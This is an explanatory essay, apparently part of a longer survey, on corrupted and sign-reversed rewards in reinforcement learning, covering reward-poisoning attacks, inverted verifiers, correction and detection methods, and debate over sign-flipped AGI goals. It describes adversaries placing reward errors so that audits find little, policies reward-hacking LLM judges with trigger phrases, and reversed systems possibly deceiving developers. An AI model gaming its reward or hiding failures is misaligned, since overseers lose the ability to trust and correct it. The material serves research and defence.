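Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. If the best response starts with probability π₀, the time needed is at least proportional to π₀^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most proportional to 1/π₀ with the faulty one. The proven ratio of these times therefore grows only as the thirteenth root of 1/π₀.

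The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and responses that don't share features. It also depends on the ordinary policy gradient. Under the exponential update, the best response gains on the mediocre one at a steady rate from the first step, so this kind of stall does not occur.

In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, each prompt set two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. In some cases of unequal difficulty, though, the model learned both requirements quickly with partial credit and failed without it. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

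The faulty reward in the example still ranks the best response first, so it changes how the policy learns but not which response it should end up giving. An inverted reward changes that too, because it ranks the best response last. Shang and colleagues also identify errors that hardly matter, including a wrong reward for a response that the policy almost never gives. This is consistent with the result for the model that never wrote "python".

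### Errors that an adversary chooses

An adversary can put errors where they do the most harm. If two actions succeed 70% and 50% of the time, and random errors flip each outcome with probability e, a true success rate of p appears as e + (1 − 2e)p. The worse action still appears to succeed 50% of the time, and the gap becomes 0.2 · (1 − 2e). Random flips therefore reverse the ranking only if e is above 50%.

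An adversary can reverse the ranking of the two actions by recording successes as failures on 21% of the better action's trials, which lowers that action's apparent success rate to 49%. If the learner tries both actions equally often, this changes only 10.5% of all outcomes. J is still about 0.83, because the reward signal records 17.5% of all successes as failures and never records a failure as a success.

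The adversary also has fewer rewards to corrupt once the ranking is reversed. The learner then seldom tries the better action, and the adversary doesn't change the rewards for the worse one, so anyone who checked the recent rewards would find almost no errors.

Reward poisoning means altering rewards to steer a learner toward a policy the attacker has chosen. Research on these attacks measures their size by the total change to the rewards over T rounds of learning. An attack is considered small if this total grows more slowly than T, so that the average change per round goes to zero.

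*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether an attacker can reliably steer a learner by changing only its rewards depends on whether those rewards are bounded. When rewards are unbounded, changes totaling on the order of √T over T training steps can steer any learner that learns at the best possible rate to any policy, but when they are bounded, changing rewards alone cannot guarantee success.

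The two-action example shows why limits matter. If the worse action never succeeded, the adversary could at most lower the better action's reward to zero, which would only make the two equal. To make the worse action look strictly better, the adversary would have to invent successes for it and keep doing so as long as the learner kept choosing it. The total change to the rewards would then grow in proportion to T.

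An attack can also fail if each change to the reward is too small. In a small simulated task from *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an attacker limited to changing each reward by less than 0.0069 could not enforce the target policy in the long run.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The test checks whether there is a reward function of the same linear form, within a size limit, that makes each target action better than every alternative by some positive margin. The function must also leave rewards unchanged wherever the learner follows the target policy, so that the attacker has nothing more to alter once the attack succeeds. If such a function exists, an attack can succeed with little total change to the rewards.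 If not, the total change required grows in proportion to T, even against a standard algorithm with no special defences.

An environment's structure can make it resistant to poisoning. Suppose the actions are three evenly spaced doses (low, medium and high) and the reward is linear in the dose. The reward for the medium dose is always the average of the other two, so no linear reward makes it strictly the best. This protection holds for the linear model, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to the real environment, which is often not linear.

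### Learning when the total corruption is limited

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies how much a learner must lose if the adversary has a fixed budget. The learner's task is a bandit, in which it repeatedly picks one of K actions and sees that action's reward. Its examples of corruption include fake restaurant reviews and software that makes an advert look unpopular. The budget C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any action's reward in that round. The paper measures the learner's loss as regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action.

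Standard algorithms are fragile because they rely on a short early phase of exploration, whose length grows only with log T, where T is the number of rounds. Corruption during that phase can make an algorithm permanently discard the best action. With a gap of 0.2 between two actions and 10,000 rounds, log T divided by the squared gap is about 230, so the algorithm chooses between them after a few hundred trials, up to a constant factor.

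Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the learner in parallel at different speeds. The slower copies are more robust because they use only a small sample of the rounds, and so are exposed to only a small share of the corruption. Their conclusions can override those of the faster copies. The algorithm's regret grows linearly with the total corruption, C, which doesn't have to be known in advance.

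They also prove that any algorithm that learns at the usual fast rate from clean rewards can lose on the order of C when an adversary corrupts the rewards. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) left a gap between a lower bound proportional to C and an upper bound proportional to K · C.

These guarantees are useful if C is small compared with T, because the loss per round then goes to zero. They offer little protection against a lasting sign error, which corrupts every round and makes C grow in proportion to T.

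### When the reward channel itself is corrupt

Some reward errors recur whenever the agent is in a particular situation. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In their model, each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns this into the reward the agent observes.

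They prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can reliably do well. The proof uses inversion. For any world, imagine a mirror world with true reward 1 − r(s) and corruption function C_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is

C_s(1 − (1 − r(s))) = C_s(r(s)),

which is the same as in the original. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and over t steps its true returns in the two worlds add up to t.

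An agent cannot tell from rewards alone that somebody has inverted them. Suppose that true returns range from 0.1t to 0.9t in both the original world and the mirror world. An agent that earns 0.9t in one earns 0.1t in the other. The safest choice earns 0.5t in each and still has a regret of 0.4t, half of the largest possible regret, 0.8t. In general, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

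Everitt and colleagues also consider a much milder case than one where any corruption is possible. At most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high true rewards. Even so, an agent that maximises observed reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. For ten such states, this is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do equally badly.

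A few corrupt states can make nearly every reward the agent receives wrong, because the agent chooses where to spend its time and can settle in one of them. The corruption budget C in the bandit results rules this out by limiting the total corruption over time.

To avoid being misled, the agent needs information about a state's reward that doesn't come from that state. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a trusted state or from more than 2q different states, since a majority of those observations must be right. A person who reviews recordings of the robot in the shower could provide such an observation, because water on the sensor doesn't affect the review.

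### Flipped human preferences

People who compare two answers sometimes choose the worse one. If these mistakes are random and happen less than half the time, the better answer still wins on average. But a reward model can learn a preference from mistakes that follow a pattern.

Suppose the better answer is the shorter one in half of all pairs. Raters choose wrongly in 60% of those pairs and in only 10% of the others, for an overall error rate of 35%. A reward model gives one bonus to the better answer and another to the longer answer, and uses the logistic function to turn score differences into choice probabilities. Fitting the model to these choices gives bonuses of 0.90 for quality and 1.30 for length, so it scores a longer, worse answer above a shorter, better one. If raters instead made errors at random in 35% of pairs, the bonuses would be 0.62 for quality and 0 for length. A policy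 trained with the first reward model could raise its score on every prompt by writing more.

There is less direct evidence here than for verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study by Li, Kethireddy and Das on preference errors that depend on features of the options. In some settings, these errors significantly harmed a leading method designed to withstand noisy labels, and a method without explicit noise removal often did better.

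### When the pattern matters more than the rate

The pattern of errors matters more than their rate if an adversary chooses which rewards to change. It also matters more if the policy can trigger the errors on most prompts and earns more that way than by attempting the task. If the policy cannot use the errors, J is a better guide, though a wrong answer key can still do less damage than you would expect from its negative J.

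Real verifiers have both kinds of fault. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false positives that already existed in a programming benchmark's unit tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. Each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so the model had no general trick to learn.

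Language-model judges are easier to exploit, because one phrase can work on every prompt. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge approved. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether a policy finds an exploitable error can depend on chance.

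## Detecting a reversed reward and correcting it

If a developer knows that a verifier is always wrong, swapping its two verdicts makes it perfect. A verifier that is wrong only somewhat more often than chance is also useful, because a simple formula can recover the true reward on average. This works only if the developer knows both error rates and the errors depend only on whether a response is correct.

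### Turning the reward back

As before, the average observed reward s for a response with true reward r is

E[s | r] = FPR + J · r.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, solve this equation for r. Their backward correction takes the same form as the earlier one by Wang, Liu and Li, and replaces each observed reward with

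ŝ = (s − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

Here FNR is the false-negative rate, 1 − TPR, so the denominator is J. The average corrected reward is therefore

E[ŝ | r] = (FPR + J · r − FPR) / J = r.

If J is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign, so a rejected response gets a higher corrected reward than an accepted one.

| TPR | FPR | J | Corrected reward if accepted | Corrected reward if rejected | Standard deviation for a correct response |
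|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.7 | −0.14 | 1.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | −4 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 | −49 | 51 | 50 |

The first two verifiers give opposite verdicts, but after correction they provide the same rewards with the same amount of noise. As J approaches zero, as in the last two, the corrected reward still averages 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, but its standard deviation grows in proportion to 1/|J|. At J = 0, the correct reward can't be recovered from the verdicts.

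Standard GRPO cancels most of this correction. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the FPR term, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the magnitude of J, leaving only its sign. The correction therefore has no effect when J is positive and flips the sign of every advantage when J is negative. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid the cancellation by dividing instead by an estimate of the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. Their corrected gradient is approximately unbiased for GRPO and exactly unbiased for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

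### A correction that cannot undo an inversion

The backward correction needs both error rates. Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies each response's ∇ log π by a weight, which is FNR if the verifier accepts the response and FNR − 1 if it rejects it. The average weights are

correct response: (1 − FNR) · FNR + FNR · (FNR − 1) = 0,

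incorrect response: FPR · FNR + (1 − FPR) · (FNR − 1) = −J.

The forward correction's update equals, on average, J times the update that clean rewards would give. When J is positive, it makes incorrect responses less probable and does not act on correct ones. When J is negative, it makes incorrect responses more probable, so the forward correction cannot repair a reversed verifier.

The correction also leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, because both weights equal the observed reward s minus the constant TPR, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not affect that average. With or without the correction, the average update is J times the clean one. Any benefit must therefore come from lower variance or from scaling the advantages differently. An earlier version of the paper describes standardising the weights within each group, which would produce the same advantages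 as no correction. The current version uses a fixed or slowly changing scale instead.

### Results with positive J

Cai and colleagues trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on maths problems. In the main test they added errors with FPR = 0.1 and FNR = 0.2, so J was 0.7. In another test J ranged from 0.35 to 0.75. They never tested a negative J. Their theory assumes that J is positive, and their code keeps the denominator above zero, so a developer would have to change the code before using it on an inverted verifier.

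At J = 0.7, both corrections recovered most of the accuracy lost to noise on six maths benchmarks. The noise also damaged other abilities. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 73.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, before training and 43.9% after training on uncorrected rewards. It scored 73.8% with the backward correction and 74.2% with the forward correction.

The theory doesn't explain such a large difference, because the uncorrected update has the right average direction. One possible cause is GRPO's normalisation. If a model answers correctly eight times and the verifier wrongly rejects one of the answers, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. A run with uncorrected rewards and a fixed scale would show how much of the improvement comes from dropping the normalisation.

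A second experiment used a real rule-based checker, which sometimes rejects correct answers. To estimate the false-negative rate, the software sent about 10% of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small language-model verifier. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 15 of the 60 rejections it receives. The estimate is then 150 false negatives among 550 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 0.27.

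| Model | Rule-based checker | With TinyV's second opinions | With second opinions and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 39.7% | 40.1% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

These are average accuracies over the six benchmarks. The gains over the plain checker are small, and the fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, solved slightly fewer problems when it had eight attempts at each (26.8% instead of 27.7%). The estimate of the FNR also assumes that every answer the checker accepts is correct, which is false for an inverted checker because it accepts only wrong answers.

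### The mirror image

Suppose a verifier accepts 26% of a policy's answers. The policy might be right 20% of the time and the verifier good, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Or the policy might be right 80% of the time and the verifier misleading, with the two rates swapped:

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

The second case is the first with "correct" and "incorrect" exchanged. Any given answer has the same chance of acceptance in both cases, so collecting more verdicts doesn't help distinguish the cases, even though J is 0.8 in one and −0.8 in the other. This is Everitt and colleagues' mirror-world argument applied to a verifier.

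Knowing the policy's accuracy is not enough either. If a trusted benchmark shows that the policy is right 20% of the time, an acceptance rate of 26% could also come from a TPR of 0.1 and an FPR of 0.3, which give J = −0.2.

A second verifier helps only if the developer already trusts one of the two. If their errors are independent given whether the answer is correct, the covariance between their verdicts is a(1 − a) · J₁ · J₂, where a is the policy's accuracy. A negative covariance shows that one verifier is inverted but not which one. A positive covariance could come from two good verifiers or two inverted ones. The developer therefore needs some answers whose correctness is known independently, or a good reason to believe that a particular verifier is better than chance.

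### How many trusted labels are enough?

With trusted labels for n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect responses, a developer can estimate J by subtracting one acceptance rate from the other. The standard error is

SE = √(TPR · (1 − TPR) / n₁ + FPR · (1 − FPR) / n₀).

If both rates are near 0.5 and there are 200 responses of each kind, the standard error of the estimated J is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05. An estimate of −0.1 is then two standard errors below zero, which is fairly good evidence that the verifier is misleading. But if the true J is −0.1, about half of all samples of this size will give an estimate closer to zero. With 400 responses of each kind, the chance of an estimate at least two standard errors below zero rises to about 80%. If the true J is −0.01, reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 20,000 responses of each kind.

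Exact inversion is much easier to detect. A verifier that guesses at random would misjudge three correct and three incorrect responses in a row only once in 64 attempts on average, though this is not the probability that a verifier with that result is guessing.

The standard error also depends on how the developer collects the labels. A model with 12.8% accuracy gives only about 51 correct answers in a random sample of 400, so the standard error is 0.075. Several answers to the same problem also provide less information than answers to different problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem. If the 200 responses of each kind came from 25 problems with eight responses each, that correlation would raise the standard error from 0.05 to about 0.11.

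Trusted labels can also contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers Zhu and Kang collected for their experiment were correct. If such mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's own, they shrink the estimate of J by 16.4% but don't change its sign. If the labels and the verifier rely on the same faulty answer key, the verifier could look perfect.

### Testing the sign in code

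A developer can catch a sign error in the software before training starts by passing one response known to be good and one known to be bad through the whole reward calculation, then making a single small update. The good response should become more probable relative to the bad one. The test should cover the whole calculation because two sign errors can cancel. Ziegler and colleagues introduced their bug while reorganising code, so the test should run again after every code change.

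The KL penalty needs its own test. If all responses get the same reward, one update should bring the policy closer to the reference model. The policy has to start slightly away from the reference model, because the penalty's gradient is zero where the two are equal and the test would miss a reversed sign.

These tests can pass even if someone swapped the labels in the training data, since the code would be working correctly on wrong inputs. A person has to check some examples from the data to catch that mistake.

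### What to watch during training

The algorithm raises whatever reward it receives, so a rising training reward shows only that the algorithm is working. In the run by Rad and colleagues that collapsed at J = −0.1, the training reward would have risen from 0.587 to 0.600 if the training problems were about as hard as the held-out ones. Self-generated rewards can also hide a collapse. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its training reward rose.

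The initial reward level is more informative. If a model solves 13% of problems, an exactly inverted verifier would reward it on the other 87% instead.

Accuracy on held-out tasks reveals the damage, provided that a separate, trusted checker grades the answers. If the inverted verifier grades them instead, a collapse in accuracy looks like an improvement. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted reward beside the training reward, as well as an estimate of J with its uncertainty at the start and end of training. With 594 held-out problems and a starting accuracy of about 13%, a difference of four percentage points between two measurements is roughly two standard errors. Chance alone would therefore seldom cause a four-point drop in a single comparison, and stopping training after such a drop would preserve most of the model's ability if the decline is gradual.

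After stopping, it is better to return to an earlier checkpoint than to correct the reward and continue from the current one. In the run that collapsed, accuracy fell from 12.8% to 0.16%. The share of groups of eight responses with at least one correct answer therefore fell from about two-thirds to 1.3%, so even with a perfect verifier there would be very few correct responses to reinforce.

Held-out accuracy can mislead in both directions. It can fall early and rise later, as in the five-response example, and a rise doesn't prove that the reward is correct, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with wrong-answer rewards. An accuracy test would also miss the malicious answers that o3-mini gave to unrelated questions. Finding those answers takes a separate test or a human reader.

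J can change during training, and an outdated estimate can make the correction fail. If Ĵ is the estimate, the average corrected reward for right answers exceeds the average for wrong ones by J/Ĵ. For the earlier verifier whose J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03 as its false-positive rate rises, a correction based on the original rates would give a gap of about −0.06 and so favour wrong answers. If the verifier is good but the estimate has the wrong sign, the correction reverses a useful reward. Developers should re-estimate J on the policy's latest responses and stop using the verifier when the estimate is too close to zero to determine J's sign.

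### Why exploitable errors survive correction

In the earlier example of the verifier that accepts anything containing "python", half of the policy's answers are code, which is always wrong, and the other half are step-by-step answers, which are right 20% of the time. The FPR is 0.56 and J is 0.44, so the backward correction gives 1 to accepted answers and −1.25 to rejected ones. Code answers therefore get an average reward of 1 instead of their true 0, and step-by-step answers get −0.8 instead of 0.2. The correction is right on average over all wrong answers but wrong for each style, and the policy still gets more reward by writing code.

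When a verifier's errors depend on more than whether the answer is correct, knowing J exactly would not help, because the correction gives every accepted answer the same reward. The forward correction has the same weakness. Cai and colleagues show that, with such errors, the average update contains an additional term, the covariance between the weights and the gradient among equally correct responses. They suggest checking whether superficial features of a response predict the verdict, and improving the verifier if they do.

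Reversing the reward when J is negative can fail for a similar reason. If the answer key is wrong for one question, swapping the verdicts rewards every response except the keyed answer, so nonsense earns as much as the right answer. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction also failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. No published work has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can exploit.

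According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required one on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Other researchers retrained a language-model judge on phrases known to fool it, which cut average false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

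## Could a sign error make a powerful system pursue the worst outcome?

A developer who finds a reversed reward can stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint, provided the system has not yet done anything irreversible. After OpenAI disclosed the GPT-2 accident, users of the forum LessWrong discussed what the same bug might do in a system powerful enough to act before anyone stops it. If that system represented human values in detail, a reversed sign could make it seek whatever people value least.

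Before the accident, Yudkowsky (2017) had described this danger in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He defines a hyperexistential risk as a "fate worse than death", in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Sotala and Gloor (2017) use the related term "suffering risk" for severe suffering on an astronomical scale in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*.

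Let V be a function that scores possible futures by human values, with 0 for an empty universe. An AGI that maximises V differs by one minus sign from an AGI that maximises −V, and the best future under −V is the worst under V. Yudkowsky concludes that a safe design should be many changes away from any design that would cause a hyperexistential catastrophe, a fate worse than death, because mistakes tend to produce designs close to the intended one. He doubts that a design can be kept that far from those that would cause ordinary extinction, since a system powerful enough to save the world is always close to one that would destroy it. Fates worse than death are a much smaller target, so they should be easier to avoid.

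The catastrophe requires five things: the sign reverses, nobody notices in time, the system stays competent, it pursues the true opposite of its goal, and the lowest-valued outcome under V is an atrocity rather than just an empty universe.

### How a sign could reverse

Yudkowsky gives the example of a cosmic ray that flips one bit in the computer's memory. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering calls this scenario "SignFlip". It says that error-correcting memory could prevent such a flip and that sign errors made by people are slightly more worrying. It compares those errors to an email from Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, in which a staff member called a hacker's message "legitimate" when he meant "illegitimate". That small mistake helped the attackers, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

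Anirandis, the LessWrong user who started the discussion, quotes an example from another contributor, Gwern. A programmer changes the meaning of a true/false setting in a database without updating all the software that reads it, and "suddenly an online learner is now actively pessimizing their target metric". Anirandis also suggests that an AGI could make such a mistake while designing its successor. A saboteur could cause the same error deliberately with a very small change.

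All of these routes depend on a single place in the system that controls the sign of the whole goal. Reward code often has one, because one line can multiply every score by the same number. A trained neural network probably has no such place, because whatever goals it has depend on many weights together. Changing the sign of one weight would be more likely to alter the network's behaviour slightly, or damage it, than to reverse its goals.

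### Would anyone notice?

One participant in the discussion considered a system that starts with no knowledge and trains on the negative of the intended objective. The participant argued that developers would turn it off, because it could not learn fast enough to stop them, and put the probability that it kills everyone before anyone notices a problem at under one in a million. The participant had made this sign error many times, and the system usually learned nothing. The participant would have given a lower estimate but distrusted extremely small probabilities.

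Another participant first estimated about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered this tenfold after reading the argument. This participant still worried that an important system might learn faster than expected, that its developers might be grossly negligent, or that training might skip the stage at which a system is misaligned but not yet clever, and noted that the bug had already happened once at a major AI company. Neither estimate rests on a calculation, and the lower one concerns extinction rather than a fate worse than death.

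Others were less confident in the developers, because careful programmers, automated tests and checking tools all fail sometimes, and disasters happen when they fail together. OpenAI's researchers, for example, were asleep during the faulty run. Anirandis replied that a system doing "the complete opposite of what it was meant to do" is easier to spot than most faults, and came to worry more about reversals that happen after deployment, when the main checks are over.

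To hide the problem, a reversed system would first need the skill to deceive its developers. If its reward were reversed from the start of training, it would have to acquire that skill while its failures were still obvious. Anirandis raised the possibility of concealment with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and came to think that a sign error could plausibly survive training only in a system that was already smart enough to think about hiding it.

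### Reversed training and reversed goals

When the reward is wrong throughout training, everything the system learns from it is wrong. Most experiments on language models are of this type, and they give the argument limited support. Misleading rewards ruined some models' performance on programming and arithmetic. The faulty GPT-2 and the o3-mini models stayed coherent, but they had learned to write before they were trained on the reversed reward. None of these experiments tested whether a model can still carry out long plans against human opposition, which the catastrophe would require.

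A goal that reverses inside a finished system is more dangerous. Suppose a system predicts the outcomes o of each possible plan and chooses the plan with the highest value of

Σ P(o | plan) · V(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Replacing V with −V does not change the predictions P or the search for plans, so the system finds the worst plan as skilfully as it would have found the best one. The closest real example is the drug-design software that proposed toxic molecules, because its predictions were just as useful after the researchers reversed part of the score.

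It is less clear that anyone will build an AGI this way. The participant who gave the one-in-a-million estimate accepted that a sign error could be dangerous if developers inserted an explicit goal into a system that already knew a great deal about the world and took the goal literally. But this participant seriously doubted that AGI would work like that. If it did, the participant added, the main problem would be the difficulty of writing down the right goal, and sign errors would be a special case of that problem.

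### Would it find the true opposite?

One objection in the discussion was that a sign error would lead to the worst outcome only if nearly everything else about the system were perfect. A system with a poor description of human welfare would not focus on people in particular and might use them as raw material, which would cause extinction rather than torture. A policy can also earn a reversed reward by doing something much easier than the opposite of the intended behaviour, such as answering 0 to every arithmetic problem.

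Reducing Suffering argues that the more precisely people specify their values, the worse the outcome of a sign flip. On this view, even a rough specification that recognises pain could lead to a great deal of suffering if its sign were flipped.

However, a powerful optimiser would also exploit the errors in a rough description. If the system had only an approximation of V, and this mistakenly gave its lowest score to some meaningless pattern of dots, the reversed system would fill the universe with dots, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Developers need the approximation to be accurate for very good futures, because the system will aim for those. They have much less reason to make it accurate for the very worst futures, and reward models trained on people's choices of the best answer get little information about them. A system could therefore work well with the correct sign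 and still be wrong about which future is worst. This objection does not apply to Yudkowsky's thought experiment, which assumes that the system contains the exact V.

Developers can't rely on such errors for protection, though. A useful system has to recognise ordinary harms to avoid them, and if its reward were reversed, it could pursue those harms even if it never found the worst one.

### Is the lowest point an atrocity?

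For many goals, the worst outcome is no worse than an empty universe. Reversing the goal of a paperclip maximiser, for example, produces a system that prevents paperclips, and an empty universe has none. Human values are different because most people think that some lives are worse than no life at all, so the worst outcome by human values is far worse than an empty universe. Reducing Suffering notes that classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness against suffering, and negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, both rank the greatest possible amount of suffering as the worst outcome.

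However, the value function determines which outcome scores lowest, and designers can choose a different function. Reducing Suffering describes "positive utilitarianism", which counts happiness and ignores suffering. Its minimum is a universe without happiness, such as an empty one.

### Value functions with a harmless minimum

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, quotes Robert Miles asking whether any utility function gives good outcomes when maximised without giving bad ones when minimised. Stuart Armstrong answered with an example that uses two excellent futures, B₁ and B₂, where U(B₁) = 1, U(B₂) = −1 and U = 0 for everything else. Under certain assumptions about which gambles between futures are possible, maximising U leads to B₁ and minimising it leads to B₂.

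Armstrong's second version, which Anirandis quotes, works with any U between 0 and 1. The system maximises X · U, where X is a trivial feature of the world that it can easily set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch. With the correct sign, it sets X = 1 and makes U as high as possible. With the sign reversed, it sets X = −1 and again makes U as high as possible.

This protects against a minus sign but not against swapped labels. If swapped labels replace U with 1 − U, the system maximises X · (1 − U), and its best choice is X = 1 and U = 0, the worst future on the scale. Swapped labels are a natural mistake when scores run from 0 to 1.

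A simpler approach is to give every future that is as bad as extinction or worse the same score of 0. A reversed system then has no reason to prefer torture to extinction, although it has no reason to avoid torture either. But a system with the correct sign may risk torture for a slightly better chance of a good future. Suppose a good future scores 1. One plan leads to a good future with a probability of 90% and to extinction otherwise, while another leads to a good future with a probability of 91% and to endless torture otherwise. The system prefers the second plan because its expected score is 0.91 rather than 0.90. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a copy of Yudkowsky's text, similarly objects that the system would have no preference between causing an existential and a hyperexistential catastrophe if those were the only options. The reader adds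 that it would also refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die.

Positive utilitarianism has an even worse drawback, because it would accept any amount of suffering in exchange for slightly more happiness. Reducing Suffering also considers an AGI that tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe mental illness. Positive utilitarianism would encourage that project, whereas an AGI that followed negative utilitarianism would not begin it. A value function that is safe against a sign flip may therefore be dangerous after a different mistake.

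### Decoy goals

Another proposal changes the system's goal so that something harmless has a lower value than anything else. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it. The goal becomes U = V + W, where W is strongly negative for such papers. If the sign of U flips, the system fills the universe with these papers.

We can check which errors this covers by assuming each unit of the universe's resources can go to flourishing (V = 1), suffering (V = −1) or decoy papers (W = −2).

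| What reverses | Goal | Best use of each unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | V + W | Flourishing (worth 1) | Good future |
| Everything | −V − W | Papers (worth 2) | No worse than paperclips |
| Only V | −V + W | Suffering (worth 1) | Hyperexistential catastrophe |
| Only W | V − W | Papers (worth 2) | No worse than paperclips |

Anirandis raised the third case, a local flip that leaves the decoy's sign unchanged. This could easily happen if V comes from a separate reward model. In the last row, the decoy creates a new danger because it can ruin a system whose values are otherwise correct.

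The decoy must also keep its weight as the number of papers grows. If only the first paper counted, a fully reversed system would make one paper and use the rest of its resources to cause suffering.

Yudkowsky rejects the simple decoy for a different reason. Nobody would make such papers if W did not exist, so an AGI trying to prevent them could do so best by leaving W out of its successor's goal. He suggests choosing an event that people don't care about but would happen at least once anyway, and weighting it so that the system spends only a little effort preventing it.

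Baumann does not think the AGI's incentive to remove the decoy is insurmountable, because the system could also value keeping its goals unchanged, though he concedes that it is unclear how to build this in. He also discusses agents that choose a complete policy in advance, which could treat the decoy as important whenever doing so helps their original goal. That may work against threats, but the goal itself would contain no decoy, so a sign error would still make the system act against the original values.

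Baumann's main concern is extortion, which Yudkowsky also discusses. An AGI that cares about V gives an extortionist a reason to threaten the worst outcome under V, even if the sign of V is correct. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed decoys against threats in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goals" in 2017, and Yudkowsky reached a similar idea independently.

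A decoy against threats has to meet harder conditions than a decoy against sign errors, because there is an opponent to convince. The extortionist must believe that the system cares about the decoy, and must find threatening it about as attractive as threatening the original goal. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, names private information as an obstacle, because neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the different threats are. Baumann's preferred decoy, which becomes active only when someone makes a threat, would not help against a sign error, because no threat would activate it.

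### Leaving the worst outcomes out of the goal

Yudkowsky's preferred solution for early AGI is never to encode human values completely, especially the parts that identify fates worse than death. The AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effects on the world that its operators had not approved. Reversing its goal might still kill everyone, but the goal would contain no description of anything worse. If such a system learned from labelled examples, people could label death and all worse fates simply as "bad".

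The drawback is that developers could not ask an early AGI to learn human values in general, because anything that identifies the best futures under V also identifies the worst. Another reader on Arbital doubted that the two can be separated at all, arguing that learning that someone values being free of pain requires a comparison with being in pain.

This solution is also hard to apply to language models, which learn about cruelty from ordinary text. Yudkowsky's proposal concerns what the goal contains, and a model can know about torture without aiming for it. But training can strengthen a model's representation of malicious characters, as GPT-4o's "toxic persona" shows, so keeping suffering out of the reward might not be enough.

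Reducing Suffering offers a calculation about whether an AGI's goal should mention suffering. If the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, telling the AGI to oppose suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while a sign flip could cause the full amount. The instruction would do more harm than good if the probability of a flip were above one in a million. The essay uses this figure as an illustration and does not estimate the probability of a flip. The calculation assumes that a reversed system would cause no suffering without the instruction.

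### Checks before and after deployment

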